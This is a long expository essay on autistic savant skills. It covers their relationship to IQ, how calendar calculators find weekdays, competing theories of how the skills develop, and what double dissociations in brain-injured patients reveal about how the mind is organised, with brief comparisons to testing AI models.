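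Some studies found no link between savant skills and general ability. Bölte and Poustka compared the IQ profiles of autistic people with and without savant skills. The two groups differed only on Digit Span, a test of repeating strings of numbers, according to *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants* (2017). But the savant group had only about 33 people (13% of 254), so the study could have missed a modest difference in overall IQ. Simply Psychology's *Identification Of Exceptional Skills In Autistic Children* summarises a more recent study that found no significant relationship between exceptional skills and intellectual disability. The 20-point gap among 2,744 children deserves more weight than either finding.

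The link may also be stronger for some skills than for others. Besides her 51 preschoolers with average non-verbal IQs, Rapin asked about 125 children whose non-verbal IQs averaged 46. Parents reported a gift for letters and numbers in 26% of the more able group and 10% of the less able group. For music, the figures were 28% and 23%, a negligible difference in groups of this size.

There may be a minimum level of general ability below which talents don't appear. Howlin and colleagues' participants had non-verbal IQs as low as 28, but Meilleur and colleagues note that nobody with a talent scored below 50. Many people in Rapin's less able group must also have been below 50, yet 44% of the group's parents reported an unusually good memory. Rapin let parents use whatever standard they liked, though, whereas Howlin and colleagues required a skill to stand out among people of the same age. So the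 minimum, if it is real, may apply only to talents that meet that standard. Very low IQ scores are also hard to trust, since they can mean the person couldn't take much of the test.

### Why laboratory peaks go with lower IQ scores

For their second study, Meilleur and colleagues tested perception directly. They selected 43 autistic people and 38 non-autistic controls, all over 14 and none with more than five years of formal training in music or art. Everyone had scored above the 25th percentile on Raven's, and the two groups had similar Raven's scores. One task measured the smallest pitch difference a person could hear. The other was a difficult version of the Wechsler block design test, in which people copied a pattern with coloured blocks.

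The researchers counted a *perceptual peak* when someone's result on a task was at least one standard deviation above their own Wechsler IQ. Of the autistic participants with usable results, 57.5% had a peak on at least one task, compared with 13.2% of the controls. This time, the autistic people with a peak had a lower average Wechsler IQ, about 89 compared with about 104 for those without one. The two groups' Raven's scores hardly differed.

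Much of that reversal follows from the definition. Suppose pitch perception had nothing to do with IQ. Someone with an IQ of 85 would then need only an average ear to have a peak, and half of such people would qualify. Someone with an IQ of 115 would need to be in the top 2%. More generally, if task scores and IQ have the same spread and correlate at *r*, the correlation between IQ and the gap (task score minus IQ) is

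−√((1 − *r*) / 2).

The correlation between IQ and how far a person's task score exceeds their IQ is −0.71 when the task is unrelated to IQ. It is still −0.5 when task scores and IQ correlate at 0.5, so people with lower IQs tend to have bigger gaps even when people with higher IQs do better on the task. Meilleur and colleagues recognise that their definition favours this result. They matched autistic people and controls on Raven's to avoid circularity when comparing the two groups.

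The researchers matched the groups on Raven's, but the autistic group's average Wechsler IQ was 13 points lower, so its peaks were measured from a lower starting point. Even if the autistic participants had done no better on the tasks than the controls, about 27% of them would have had a peak on any one task, compared with about 6% of controls, assuming task scores correlated with IQ at 0.5. The actual figures were 38% for block design and 47% for pitch, compared with 6% and 9% for controls. Some of the excess is real, because the autistic group clearly heard smaller differences in pitch. Its advantage on block design was smaller and could have been due to chance. But the headline comparison of 57.5% with 13.2% makes autistic perception look more exceptional than the task scores do.

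Meilleur and colleagues also suggest that peaks may depend on something other than general intelligence, since they were unrelated to Raven's. That doesn't follow, because the gap between the perceptual task score and Wechsler IQ will be unrelated to Raven's whenever both are equally closely related to that test, even if both relationships are strong.

If the peaks came from one general perceptual gift, people with a peak in hearing should often have had one in vision too. Of the 33 autistic people who completed both tasks, eight (24%) had both peaks. Chance alone would give 18%, and the difference was not statistically significant. Even a larger difference would not easily confirm a shared gift, because a low IQ widens the gap between IQ and performance on both tasks. In an earlier analysis of the same participants, though, the researchers used the scores themselves from a wider set of perceptual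 tasks and found that they rose and fell together in autistic people, independently of intelligence. Reducing each score to "peak" or "no peak" may have hidden such a pattern.

The study also found no significant link between musical talent and a peak in pitch discrimination, but the result narrowly missed the usual threshold (*p* = 0.062), and the estimated odds of a peak were about 20 times higher for people with the talent. The group was too small to tell whether sharp hearing and musical talent go together.

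### When the IQ test understates ability

A Wechsler test has ten or more parts, each with its own spoken instructions, and several require spoken answers. These demands can lower a person's score. *Autism-Specific Covariation in Perceptual Performances* gives the example of children with a hearing impairment, who score in the average range on Raven's but in the range for intellectual disability on the Wechsler verbal scale. Few people would conclude that these children have low general ability and that their Raven's score reflects an isolated skill.

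Many autistic people also have uneven abilities. In *Discrepancy between WISC-III and WISC-IV Cognitive Profile in Autism Spectrum*, 69% of autistic children scored at least 12 points higher on the perceptual part of a Wechsler test than on the verbal part, compared with 21% of typical children. But only one of 15 children with Asperger syndrome, a diagnosis then given to autistic people without early language delay, scored that much higher on the perceptual part, and most of the 15 did better on the verbal part. As Joseph, Tager-Flusberg and Lord (2002) warned, averaging over a mixed group can cancel out large individual differences in opposite directions.

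Soulières, Dawson and colleagues (2011), in *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence II*, describe their earlier study, in which autistic people scored 30 percentile points higher on Raven's than on the Wechsler scales, while typical people scored about the same on both. Bölte, Dziobek and Poustka (2008), in *The Level and Nature of Autistic Intelligence Revisited*, tried to replicate this with 48 autistic people and found a difference of only nine percentile points. The difference appeared only in people with Wechsler IQs below 85. Bölte and colleagues called the claim that researchers had underestimated autistic intelligence "somewhat premature".

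The two findings are closer than they sound, because a percentile point covers more IQ points at the extremes than in the middle. Bölte and colleagues' autistic group averaged 72 on the Wechsler scales and 82 on Raven's. That ten-point rise takes a person from the 3rd percentile to the 12th, while a rise from 95 to 105 would take someone from the 37th to the 63rd. A comparison group with other psychiatric diagnoses and similarly low IQs showed no such gain, even though people picked for a low score on one test tend to do a little better on another.

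Courchesne, Meilleur and colleagues (2015), in *Autistic children at risk of being underestimated*, tested 30 autistic children aged 6 to 12 who spoke few words or none. None could complete the Wechsler test. The researchers then gave them a version of Raven's in which the child fits a loose piece into a board, and used jigsaw puzzles to train any child who didn't understand the task. Twenty-six completed it, and 17 of those scored in the normal range, which the researchers set at the 5th percentile and above. Three reached the 90th percentile. The group's average was equivalent to an IQ of about 83, so many of the children did have difficulties with reasoning, but far less severe ones than their schools had assumed.

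Meilleur and colleagues distinguish "true" intellectual disability, which also appears on non-verbal tests, from a "false" kind, in which limited speech lowers the IQ score of someone who reasons well without words. In the false kind, an apparent dissociation between a skill and general ability is partly an effect of the test. Laurent Mottron, one of the three researchers, goes further, according to Marsa, and holds that the peaks disappear once researchers use fairer tests. His team's data give this view some support. On average, autistic participants did better on the perceptual tasks than their Wechsler scores would predict, but not better than their Raven's scores would.

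But Raven's could be the misleading test. It consists of visual patterns, and people with unusually good visual perception might do well on it without being equally good at other kinds of reasoning. Soulières and colleagues partly answer this objection by testing 32 adults with Asperger syndrome, a group that usually has no special strength in block design. These adults averaged the 74th percentile on Raven's and the 47th on the Wechsler scales. But the non-autistic controls also scored 12 percentile points higher on Raven's than on the Wechsler scales, and the difference for children with Asperger syndrome was not significantly larger than for their controls. Bölte and colleagues say that researchers need to follow people over time and see which test better predicts how they manage in life. Until somebody does, it is safest to treat a low Wechsler score in a person with little speech as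 a lower limit on that person's ability. Researchers will face the same problem when they choose a test of an AI model's general ability.

Some savants' skills would still be unusual for their IQ even if a better test raised their scores. Another 10 or 20 points would bring NP's score to 70 or 80, and most people with scores like that can't learn a sonata-length piece in a few hearings.

### How striking cases get into the literature

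Researchers usually learn about savants because someone found them remarkable. A boy with an IQ of 60 who plays the piano brilliantly may become the subject of a journal article, but a boy with the same IQ who plays poorly will not. Older definitions also biased the selection of cases. Bennett (2012) explains in *An Investigation into the Clinical and Cognitive Correlates of Savant Skills* that these definitions were based on the assumption that savants had an intellectual impairment, which researchers reconsidered only after reports of outstanding talents in intellectually able autistic people. Cases collected under the older definitions were bound to combine high skill with low IQ.

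Howlin told Marsa that the same bias affects studies of autism in general. Psychologists mostly see autistic people who are struggling, so the studies include too few people with both a talent and a high IQ.

A rough calculation shows that a few striking cases reveal little about everyone else. Suppose that musical skill and general ability correlate at 0.5 across the population and both follow bell curves. Fewer than two people in a million would then be at least three standard deviations above average in music and have an IQ below 85. In a country of 60 million, that is still about 100 people, of whom only one or two would have an IQ below 70. Bell curves are unreliable this far from the average, so these numbers are only illustrative, but journals could publish many case reports of such people even if musical skill and general ability were moderately related.

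Chance can't be the full explanation, though. Meilleur and colleagues estimate that at least half of people with such abilities are autistic, while autistic people are a small minority of the population. Something about autism makes very uneven ability profiles more likely.

### What general ability adds to a savant skill

Some researchers have looked for a narrower ability that savants share. *Defining the clinical and cognitive phenotype of child savants* found that autistic children with savant skills had "highly superior" working memory, the capacity to hold information in mind and manipulate it. Bennett found that concentration and working memory best predicted which intellectually able autistic children had a savant skill. Child prodigies, who have exceptional skills without the same disabilities, show a similar strength. Marsa describes a 2012 study by the psychologist Joanne Ruthsatz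 in which six of eight prodigies scored in the 99.9th percentile for working memory.

Strong working memory doesn't cleanly separate savant skills from general ability, because Wechsler tests include working memory in the overall IQ, and the savants in Bennett's study also scored higher on several other measures of intelligence. Not every savant has strong working memory. NP could repeat only five digits, and Heavey (1997) found that ten calendar calculators remembered more calendar-related material than people with the same IQs but had no general memory advantage.

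Calendar calculation provides a more direct test, because researchers can check a savant's answers. O'Connor, Cowan and Samella (2000), in *Calendrical calculation and intelligence*, studied ten calendar calculators with IQs from 50 to 97. Those with higher IQs were more accurate and knew more about the calendar's regularities. Accuracy, speed and the range of years a person could handle also correlated with scores on Digit Symbol, a timed symbol-copying subtest of the Wechsler intelligence scales. The researchers concluded that the talent depends on intelligence. With only ten people, a correlation has to exceed about 0.63 to be statistically significant, so the true relationship could be much weaker than the one measured.

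Even a strong correlation would leave most of the skill unexplained. All ten calculators had below-average IQs, and the great majority of people with higher IQs can't name the weekday of a date in 1843. General ability seems to make an autistic person more likely to develop a talent, and it probably affects how skilled a calendar calculator becomes. But a person can score well below average even on a fair test and still acquire a skill that almost nobody else has. The evidence therefore supports a partial separation, in which general ability helps but doesn't set a fixed limit on a single skill.

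## How savant skills are produced

Calendar calculation is one of the easiest savant skills to study, because every question has a single right answer and researchers can time the reply. Savants can rarely explain their method, so researchers have to infer it from the savants' speed, their mistakes and the range of years they can handle.

### The arithmetic behind a weekday

Cook, in *Determining Days of the Week*, describes a method for dates in the 1900s that people can learn to do in their heads. For 18 September 1990, take the last two digits of the year (90). Add the number of leap years since 1900, which is 90 divided by 4, ignoring the remainder (22). Then add a code for September (6) and the day of the month (18):

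90 + 22 + 6 + 18 = 136 = (19 × 7) + 3.

Only the remainder, 3, matters. If Sunday is 1 and Monday is 2, the answer is Tuesday.

The method works because weekdays repeat every seven days, so the person can discard whole weeks. An ordinary year is 52 weeks and one day long, which moves each date forward by one weekday, and a leap day moves it by one more. The month codes make the same correction within a year. January's code is 1. September 1 comes 243 days after January 1, which is 34 weeks and five days, so September's code is 6. For January and February dates in a leap year, the person subtracts 1, because the leap day hasn't happened yet.

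Someone who never does this sum could get the same answer from regularities in the calendar. A date falls on the same weekday every 28 years, because it moves forward one weekday each year and one more for each of the seven leap days, which adds up to exactly five weeks. Since 18 September 1990 was a Tuesday, 18 September was also a Tuesday in 1962 and 2018. The pattern breaks across a century year that has no leap day, such as 1900 or 2100. Within any year, September and December start on the same weekday because they begin 91 days, or 13 weeks, apart, so 18 December 1990 was also a Tuesday.

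There are only 14 possible year calendars, since a year can start on any of seven weekdays and either has a leap day or doesn't. The calendar for 1990 is also correct for 2001, 2007 and 2018. A person who memorises the 14 calendars, and which years go with each, can find the weekday of any date in a century without learning all 36,525 dates one by one.

### Telling memory from calculation

A savant who names the weekday for a given date might be remembering it, using a regularity in the calendar, or calculating it. Each method should produce a different pattern of results.

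| Method | Years the person can handle | Response times | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory for dates | Those they have lived through or studied | About the same for near and distant dates | Scattered across the week |
| Calendar regularities | Can extend beyond any calendar they have seen | Shorter when the previous question gives a clue | Often the same error throughout a month or year |
| Arithmetic | Any that the formula covers | Longer when the sum has more steps | Often one weekday out |

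One person can use more than one method. *Two Day-Date Processing Methods in an Autistic Savant Calendar Calculator* (De Marco, Iavarone and Santoro, 2015) describes FB, an Italian man in his early twenties. He made six errors on 492 dates from the previous 20 years and the next 20. Past dates took him 3.3 seconds on average, and older ones took no longer than recent ones. Future dates took 23.7 seconds on average, and more distant ones took longer.

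FB often volunteered a memory along with a past date, such as a quarrel with his aunt over a banana he refused to eat. For future dates, he mentioned a rule that every four years he had to "move 5 days forward". The rule is correct because a date moves forward one day of the week each year, and the leap day adds a fifth day over four years. For example, 3 April 2000 was a Monday. Sixteen years move the date forward 20 days of the week, or two full weeks and six days, so 3 April 2016 was a Sunday.

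The researchers then asked about pairs of dates linked by a calendar regularity. For future dates, FB took 14.2 seconds to answer the first question in a pair and 5.3 seconds to answer the second. For past dates, answering the first question did not speed up the second in this way. He also gave the correct date of Easter for 19 of 21 past years but could not answer for any of 21 future years. The date of Easter depends on the moon, so knowing how weekdays repeat doesn't help. The Easter results are strong evidence that he relied on memory for past dates, because they don't depend on interpreting his response times.

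Another possible method is to memorise a few "anchor" dates and count from them. Kennedy and Squire, in *An analysis of calendar performance in two autistic calendar savants*, looked for signs of this in DG, a boy who was nine when testing began, and RN, a man in his thirties. DG was right about the first day of the month 96% of the time, compared with 81% for other days, as he might be if he counted forward from the first. But he was no slower or less accurate on dates later in the month than on dates just after the first. When he was still learning the calendar for 1993, he knew 83% of the first days but only 26% of that year's dates overall, although he could have worked out the other dates in those months by counting from the first days he knew.

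Both savants did well only on years roughly within their own lifetimes, and neither seemed to know the 28-year rule. Kennedy and Squire suggest that the savants had memorised the 14 calendars.

Errors also suggest that different savants use different methods. When L.E., an autistic 18-year-old with severe difficulties in every cognitive area tested, gave a wrong answer, he was usually off by one weekday, and he was slower and less accurate on remote dates. Iavarone, Patruno and colleagues (2007), in *Error Pattern in an Autistic Savant Calendar Calculator*, took this as a sign of calculation, even though he could say little about the calendar's structure. DBC's errors had no stable pattern, and he could also answer questions in reverse, giving a date that fits a description. Mottron, Lemmens and Gagnon (2006), in *Non-Algorithmic Access to Calendar Information in a Calendar Calculator with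 Autism*, argue that he was not using an algorithm. A person who follows a fixed procedure should make the same mistake each time, and would need a different procedure to answer in reverse.

Comparisons with people who calculate deliberately also suggest that savants use a mixture of methods. *Calendar calculating savants with autism* (Jarrett, 2009) describes a study in which three autistic savants were faster and more accurate than three non-autistic calendar experts on dates from the past 50 years and the current month. The two groups did equally well on future dates. The experts used algorithms for all the dates, while the savants probably relied on memory for past dates and calculated future ones.

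Brain scans have not settled whether savants calculate weekdays or remember them. An early scan of one autistic savant found activity in areas associated with memory. Cowan and Frith's 2009 study of two savants instead found more activity in the parietal lobes, towards the top and back of the brain, during calendar questions than during arithmetic, and this activity increased as dates became more remote. Minati and Sigala (2013), in *Effective Connectivity Reveals Strategy Differences in an Expert Calculator*, offer a possible explanation. They scanned YV, a non-autistic man who uses an algorithm he can explain to name the weekdays for up to 93 dates in a minute. For dates near the present, which he had practised most, the most connected areas were mainly those involved in vision and memory. For remote dates, they were mainly frontal areas associated with effort and strategy, and his accuracy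 fell from 97% to 77%. Practice may replace calculation with memory, so the same person can appear to calculate the weekday for some dates and remember it for others.

Marc Thioux and colleagues proposed in 2006 that savants combine a large store of memorised dates with some knowledge of calendar rules and simple arithmetic. They were trying to explain how Donny, a savant, could handle any year from 1 to 9999, a range too large for memory alone. Their model predicts that some beginners will have the memories without the rules. Thioux, Klaiman and Schultz (2008), in *Memory, Rule, And Arithmetic In Calendar Calculation*, found such a person in AVK, an autistic 18-year-old. She could answer better than chance over about ten years, and did best on the current year and the year she first became interested in calendars. She couldn't match years with the same calendar or work out one month from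 another.

De Marco and colleagues cite Cowan, O'Connor and Samella (2003) as earlier evidence that savants use calendar rules. Overall, the evidence fits a gradual process in which a person memorises dates, picks up regularities from them and uses a little arithmetic to reach more distant years. But researchers have rarely followed anyone through the whole process, and some savants seem to stop at memorising dates.

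### Why some autistic people develop these skills

Practice can produce impressive mental skills in people who are not savants. Minati and Sigala describe an experiment in which two undergraduates practised mental multiplication for at least 175 hours over three years and became much faster. But few people want to spend hundreds of hours practising calendar calculation, so theories that emphasise practice have to explain why savants do.

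The psychologist Julia Simner and colleagues propose that an obsessive urge makes savants rehearse their skills far more than other people would. If so, savants should have stronger obsessional traits than other autistic people. Happé and Vital suggest that autistic people may have more time and attention for their interests because they spend less on keeping track of other people. This theory predicts that savants will have weaker social skills than other autistic people, or at least less interest in social life.

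The psychologist Richard Cowan doubts, for several reasons, that practice is enough to produce savant skills. He and Neil O'Connor point out in Budge's *It will happen on the 32nd of the month* that calendar calculation often emerges suddenly between the ages of five and eight, apparently without teaching. Cowan also followed two boys, aged five and six, who deliberately studied calendars, which fits the practice view. But they also noticed regularities and used them to work out dates in more remote years, and they were exceptionally good at arithmetic.

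Other theories start with how autistic people take in information. Happé and Vital suggest that a tendency to focus on details rather than the whole predisposes autistic people to talent. This could help an artist who draws every window of a building. Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues propose that unusually sensitive senses lead to excellent attention to detail, which combines with *systemising*, a drive to find rules of the form "if p, then q". The calendar has many such rules. For example, if March 1 is a Sunday, so is November 1. On this account, savants should have more sensitive senses, be more attentive to detail and be more inclined to systemise than other autistic people.

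Laurent Mottron's team argues that perception plays a larger and more independent role in autistic thinking, and that many autistic people are unusually good at perceiving and manipulating patterns. They propose that these strengths lead to savant skills through *veridical mapping*, the ability to notice that two structures have the same form and to remember which parts correspond. A child who links letters to sounds can read aloud, and one who links pitches to note names has absolute pitch (the ability to name a note without hearing another for comparison). *Veridical mapping in savant abilities, absolute pitch, and synesthesia* (Bouvet, Donnadieu and colleagues, 2014) argues that fixed "if p, then q" rules cannot account for savant skills in areas with many irregularities, such as English spelling and musical improvisation.

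Bouvet and colleagues studied FC, an autistic man who named all 60 notes in a test of absolute pitch. When they asked how he knew which weekday a date fell on, he turned to a piano and explained that C was Monday, D was Tuesday and so on up to B for Sunday, with the next C being the following Monday. The researchers played him notes with the names of weekdays, and he judged all 168 pairings correctly. He also gave the right weekday for 18 of 20 dates.

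FC's case is a striking example of mapping one structure onto another, but the mapping doesn't explain how he knows the weekday. If Tuesday is D, he still has to work out that 18 September 1990 was a D. The notes may help him remember or count, as any familiar sequence might. The case also can't show whether a perceptual gift came first, since his parents say he had been interested in calendars since he was six and he played music constantly.

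### Comparing savants with other autistic adults

Most of these theories describe traits that are common in autism, so comparing savants with non-autistic people does little to show what distinguishes savants from other autistic people. In *Savant syndrome has a distinct psychological profile in autism*, James Hughes and colleagues (2018) compared 44 autistic adults who reported a savant skill with 36 other autistic adults and 31 controls who had neither autism nor a savant skill. All completed online questionnaires.

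The savants reported greater sensory sensitivity and systemising than the other autistic adults. They also scored higher on a technical and spatial scale, which covers interest in technology, mathematical ability and picturing objects in space. On a measure of obsessional traits, they differed on only one of four parts, the one covering excessive worries and taking a long time to get things "just right". They did not differ significantly in attention to detail, preference for detail over the whole, or social and communication skills.

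Hughes and colleagues conclude that the results support Simner's and Baron-Cohen's theories over the theory about freed social attention. Simner and Baron-Cohen are co-authors. The support is modest. Four of 17 comparisons between the two autistic groups were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about one. The savants scored higher on a long systemising questionnaire but not significantly higher on a shorter systemising scale within another questionnaire. The result for attention to detail, an important step in Baron-Cohen's account, was inconclusive.

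The evidence against Happé and Vital is also limited. To test whether the two groups had similar social skills, the researchers had to specify how large a difference to expect. They used the gap between autistic people and winners of a mathematics Olympiad, which was probably large because most of the winners were presumably not autistic. So the result counts against a big difference, but savants could still be slightly less sociable or prefer to be alone. Contrary to the theory, however, other research cited by Daniel and Menashe found that autistic people with special abilities had better social skills than those without.

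The evidence on obsession also conflicts. *From High Intellectual Potential to Asperger Syndrome* reports that Howlin and colleagues found no particular relationship between special skills and repetitive behaviour or narrow interests. Hughes and colleagues respond that Howlin's team used only five questions, which mixed repetitive behaviour with other traits such as sensory sensitivity.

A more serious problem is that participants in the 2018 study reported for themselves whether they had a skill beyond the abilities of the general population, and nobody tested them. The databases from which the researchers recruited listed 553 of 1,483 autistic people as savants. If that label meant a prodigious skill, more than a third of them would have had one, which is hard to believe. People who consider themselves exceptionally talented may also rate themselves highly on questions about technical ability.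 The researchers support the self-reports by citing a correlation of 0.43 between the number of savant skills and technical and spatial scores. But the list of savant skills included mathematics, and the technical scale also asks about mathematics, so the two measures overlap.

Parents can also misjudge a child's abilities. *Interests and Strengths in Autism, Useful but Misunderstood* (2020) describes C.A., a young autistic calendar calculator whose parents reported that he was good at building Lego models compared with his other abilities. When researchers watched him build, he needed an adult's help every few steps.

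In the second half of the 2018 study, Hughes and colleagues taught calendar calculation to 13 autistic savants who did not list it among their skills, 10 other autistic adults and 35 controls, and measured how well they did. In about 35 minutes, participants learned which months share a starting weekday, how certain months follow one another, and that the 1st, 8th, 15th, 22nd and 29th of a month fall on the same weekday. They then answered 40 questions about 2015. Half of these had the same answer as the previous question because the two months matched.

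The savants were no more accurate than the controls. They averaged about 74% correct, compared with 77% for the controls and 58% for the other autistic adults, and the overall difference between the groups was not statistically significant. But the savants were slower, averaging 17.8 seconds on the harder questions, which had no helpful clue before them, while both other groups took about 12. On the easier questions, the savants took 14.4 seconds and the controls took 10.4.

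Hughes and colleagues think the savants took longer because they were checking their answers carefully, which would fit the "just right" scores from the questionnaire. Poor arithmetic probably doesn't explain the delay, since all three groups did equally well on a mental arithmetic test. But almost everyone got nearly full marks on that test, which involved adding two-digit numbers, so it can't show whether the savants found the calendar rules harder to apply. The extra time did not make them more accurate than the controls. Recording when participants changed or rechecked an answer would give better evidence than total time.

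The researchers also count the result against veridical mapping, which they expected to give savants an immediate advantage. This is a weak test because the tutorials told participants the rules, while the theory is about discovering regularities unaided. A better experiment would be to give people calendars without any rules and see who notices the patterns. Cowan has suggested giving children calendars and minimal instruction, though he doubts that any parents would volunteer them. Still, the controls learned to answer three quarters of the questions in about the length of a school lesson, which makes the basic skill look less mysterious. A savant who covers decades in a few seconds has gone much further, but may have started with an equally ordinary ability.

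### Acquired skills and brain stimulation

Acquired skills, like that of the boy who began calendar calculating after brain surgery, are harder to explain with the practice theories. *Creative therapy in health and disease* estimates that about 10% of savants acquired their skills through injury or disease. Snyder (2009), in *Explaining and inducing savant skills*, argues that savant skills are latent in everyone. He thinks that brains take in a lot of raw detail, but that people are normally conscious only of a processed version made up of objects and concepts. He proposes that savants have "privileged access" to the raw detail because their brains suppress it less.

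Drawing fits this idea best. Discover's *The Inner Savant* describes Nadia, who at three drew detailed horses and riders from memory. Snyder believes that ordinary four-year-olds draw their concept of a horse, with a head, legs and tail, instead of remembering how one looked. Calendar calculation fits less well, because even someone with perfect access to everything they had seen would have to learn how the calendar works to name the weekday of a date they had never looked up.

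If Snyder's theory is right and the brain normally suppresses savant skills, temporarily reducing activity in the right area should release them in ordinary people. Researchers usually test this with repetitive transcranial magnetic stimulation, in which a coil held near the head sends magnetic pulses into the brain. *The intersection of near-death experiences (NDEs) and traumatic brain injury (TBI)* (2025) cites studies in which low-frequency pulses over the left anterior temporal lobe, an area involved in word meaning, temporarily improved healthy people's creativity, such as their artistic ability or their success at puzzles that require insight.

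Even if these effects are reliable, they fall far short of a savant skill. People might draw differently because they are less inhibited, or solve a puzzle because they have stopped pursuing the obvious answer, and neither requires access to hidden raw information. A convincing test would compare real with sham stimulation in a large group, without telling participants which they had received, and other laboratories would need to replicate the result. Until they do so consistently, brain stimulation offers only weak support for Snyder's theory.

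Acquired savants are better evidence that brain changes can contribute to a skill. But these changes may also affect what a person enjoys or how long they persist at it. A patient who starts painting for eight hours a day after developing dementia could improve through practice, even if the disease caused the urge to paint.

### Whether savants can use a skill on new material

Someone who understands how a calendar works can answer unfamiliar kinds of questions about it, which memorised answers alone would not allow. Kennedy and Squire tested for this understanding by reading out two dates from one year with their weekdays and then asking about other dates in that year. DG answered 78 of 79 questions correctly. When they gave him a pair of dates whose weekdays could not occur in the same year, he thought for a while and said, "Wait, it isn't possible." After looking at one month from an unfamiliar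 year for a second, he could also answer 94% of questions about other months.

RN did no better than chance on the first task and only slightly better on the second, even with up to 30 seconds to look at the page. Yet his accuracy on ordinary date questions was 78%, close to DG's 82%, so the standard test barely showed how differently they could use what they knew. AVK, the beginner whom Thioux and colleagues studied, had the same limitation as RN, since she couldn't use one date to work out another in a different month.

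Other savants' memories also seem to follow the structure of the calendar. *The structure of savant calendrical knowledge* (Heavey, Hermelin and colleagues, 2012) reports tests in which savants were asked to memorise lists of dates without calculating their weekdays. They remembered an average of 5.9 out of eight dates when all fell on the same weekday, and 3.9 when they fell on different ones. Seven of the savants also remembered an average of 6.3 out of eight dates that were 28 years apart, but only about four when the gaps were 11 or 17 years. The weekdays matched equally well in all three lists, so working them out would not have helped more with the 28-year list. A list of Easter Sundays, which have no fixed place in the calendar's structure, gave no such advantage.

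Some savants can apply this structure to questions that trained calculators find difficult. *In Prototypical Autism, the Genetic Ability to Learn Language Is Triggered by Structured Information* (2021) reports that a savant can list years in which March begins on a Friday as quickly as they can name the weekday of 31 July 1914. Cowan gave similar questions to a Princeton mathematics professor who had invented his own method as a teenager. The professor was faster than five of six savants on ordinary twentieth-century dates and beat all six on dates from 2079 to 2099. But he struggled to name years in which March 1 was a Wednesday, while the more able savants quickly listed them in order. A study abstract reprinted by Behaviorist Book Club describes a Chinese savant who could also convert Western calendar dates to Chinese ones.

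Musical improvisation would be an even clearer case, because a player has to produce something they have not heard before. Accurate imitation is weaker evidence, though FC's piano teacher considers him better than an adult amateur at remembering melodies and playing them back immediately. FC has also composed a melody he calls "Repezik", mostly from one kind of interval, and he played it over and over. He can arrange notes in a new way, but one repetitive tune doesn't show how well he could respond to an unfamiliar style or another musician. NP's trouble with atonal music suggests that even a deep understanding of musical structure may apply only to familiar kinds of music.

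There is much less evidence that savant skills spread to other subjects. Heavey's ten calendar calculators had no general memory advantage. DG learned lists of dates and clock times better than three children his age, but learned sentences and strings of digits less well than they did. RN is a partial exception because he did better than his comparison group with digits as well as dates and times. Whether practice at one task improves others is also disputed for AI models.

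An interest can encourage learning in other areas even if the skill itself doesn't transfer. C.A. attempted biographies above his reading level because he wanted the dates. DG eventually lost interest in calendars and, according to his father, began memorising American highway maps and the weather in various cities. He seems to have kept his habit of memorising, but he still had to learn the new material.

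## What separated abilities can prove about how a mind is built

Heavey's ten calendar calculators remembered dates unusually well but had no general advantage in memory. This could mean that their memory for dates has its own mechanism. Psychologists who study brain injury have argued for decades about when such a conclusion is justified. Researchers now face the same question with AI models, because they can switch off parts of a model and see which abilities fail.

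### From test scores to mechanisms

A single dissociation may only mean that one task is harder than the other. *Double Dissociation* (Davies, 2010) gives the example of a patient who can read common words but not rare ones, which demand more of any reading system.

A double dissociation is harder to explain that way. In these invented scores, healthy people average 95 on both tests.

| Patient | Arithmetic | Grammar |
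|---|---|---|
| Ana | 92 | 41 |
| Ben | 38 | 90 |
| Carla | 90 | 70 |
| Dan | 15 | 40 |

A difference in test difficulty can't explain both patients' scores. Ana's scores alone could mean that the grammar test is harder, but Ben does far better on grammar than on arithmetic.

Carla and Dan also have opposite strengths, but Carla does better than Dan on both tests. The psychologist Tim Shallice showed that damage to one shared system could produce this pattern. Arithmetic might survive light damage but collapse under heavy damage, while grammar declines steadily as the damage increases. In that case, Carla would have light damage and Dan would have heavy damage.

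The same explanation fails for Ana and Ben. Suppose that having more of the shared system left never lowers a patient's score. Ana beats Ben at arithmetic, so she must have more of the system left than he does, but Ben beats Ana at grammar, which would require the opposite. Psychologists should therefore look for a *crossover*, in which each patient clearly beats the other on one of the tasks.

Even a crossover only rules out the possibility that a single quantity sets both scores. It doesn't show that each task has its own part of the brain, because arithmetic and grammar might use the same two components, with arithmetic depending more on one and grammar more on the other. Davies argues that psychologists should treat separate mechanisms as one candidate explanation and ask whether it fits the rest of the evidence better than the alternatives.

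A single patient can undermine a theory. In the 1960s, the leading view was that information had to pass through short-term memory to reach long-term memory. This could explain HM, who lost the ability to form new long-term memories after brain surgery but could still repeat six digits. But it could not explain KF, who had a severe head injury. He could repeat only the first of two digits he heard, yet he learned new material normally. When Shallice first heard about KF, he said such a case was theoretically impossible.

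Double dissociations can also occur between abilities that usually go together. *Wernicke's functional neuroanatomy model of language turns 150* discusses 30 patients with damage to a nerve tract that links the brain's language areas. Their scores for naming pictures and repeating words correlated at 0.73. But one patient named 95% of the pictures and repeated 60% of the words, while another named 28% and repeated 100%. Someone who knew only about those two patients would think naming and repetition were barely related.

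### People who keep one ability without another

The strongest human evidence comes from aphasia, a loss of language after brain damage. In 2005, Rosemary Varley and colleagues described three men with large injuries to the left side of the brain. The men struggled with sentences in which word order determines who did what to whom. Yet they could tell 59 − 13 from 13 − 59 and solve problems with brackets, though these tasks also depend on order and structure. *The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) cites related studies in which people with damage to language areas largely kept their general reasoning and their understanding of other people's thoughts.

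Other patients have the opposite pattern. In 1991, Lisa Cipolotti and colleagues described a woman who, after a stroke, could no longer deal with numbers above four, although her language was mostly intact. Brain scans also suggest that language and arithmetic are separate. Evelina Fedorenko's group at MIT has found that the brain's language areas respond strongly to sentences but much less to arithmetic, music or computer code.

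Unlike Varley's three patients, a high proportion of people with aphasia have substantial difficulties with numbers, according to *Evaluation of the SWAN Game‐Based Approach to Re‐Building Numeracy Skills in Aphasia*. *Lesion-symptom mapping reveals differential relationships between language and precise versus approximate numeracy* reports that these difficulties are worst in global aphasia, which affects both speech and comprehension. The evidence from the three men still stands, because a stroke can damage both abilities by destroying neighbouring areas that do different jobs. Their cases show that an adult can calculate with very little grammar, but all three had learned arithmetic before their injuries, so the cases don't show whether a child could learn to calculate without language.

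Abilities that seem to be single skills can separate further. *The componential nature of arithmetical cognition* describes a patient with aphasia who was very poor at recalling arithmetic facts but excellent at working out answers from facts already known. For example, someone might work out 6 × 7 by adding 6 to the answer for 6 × 6.

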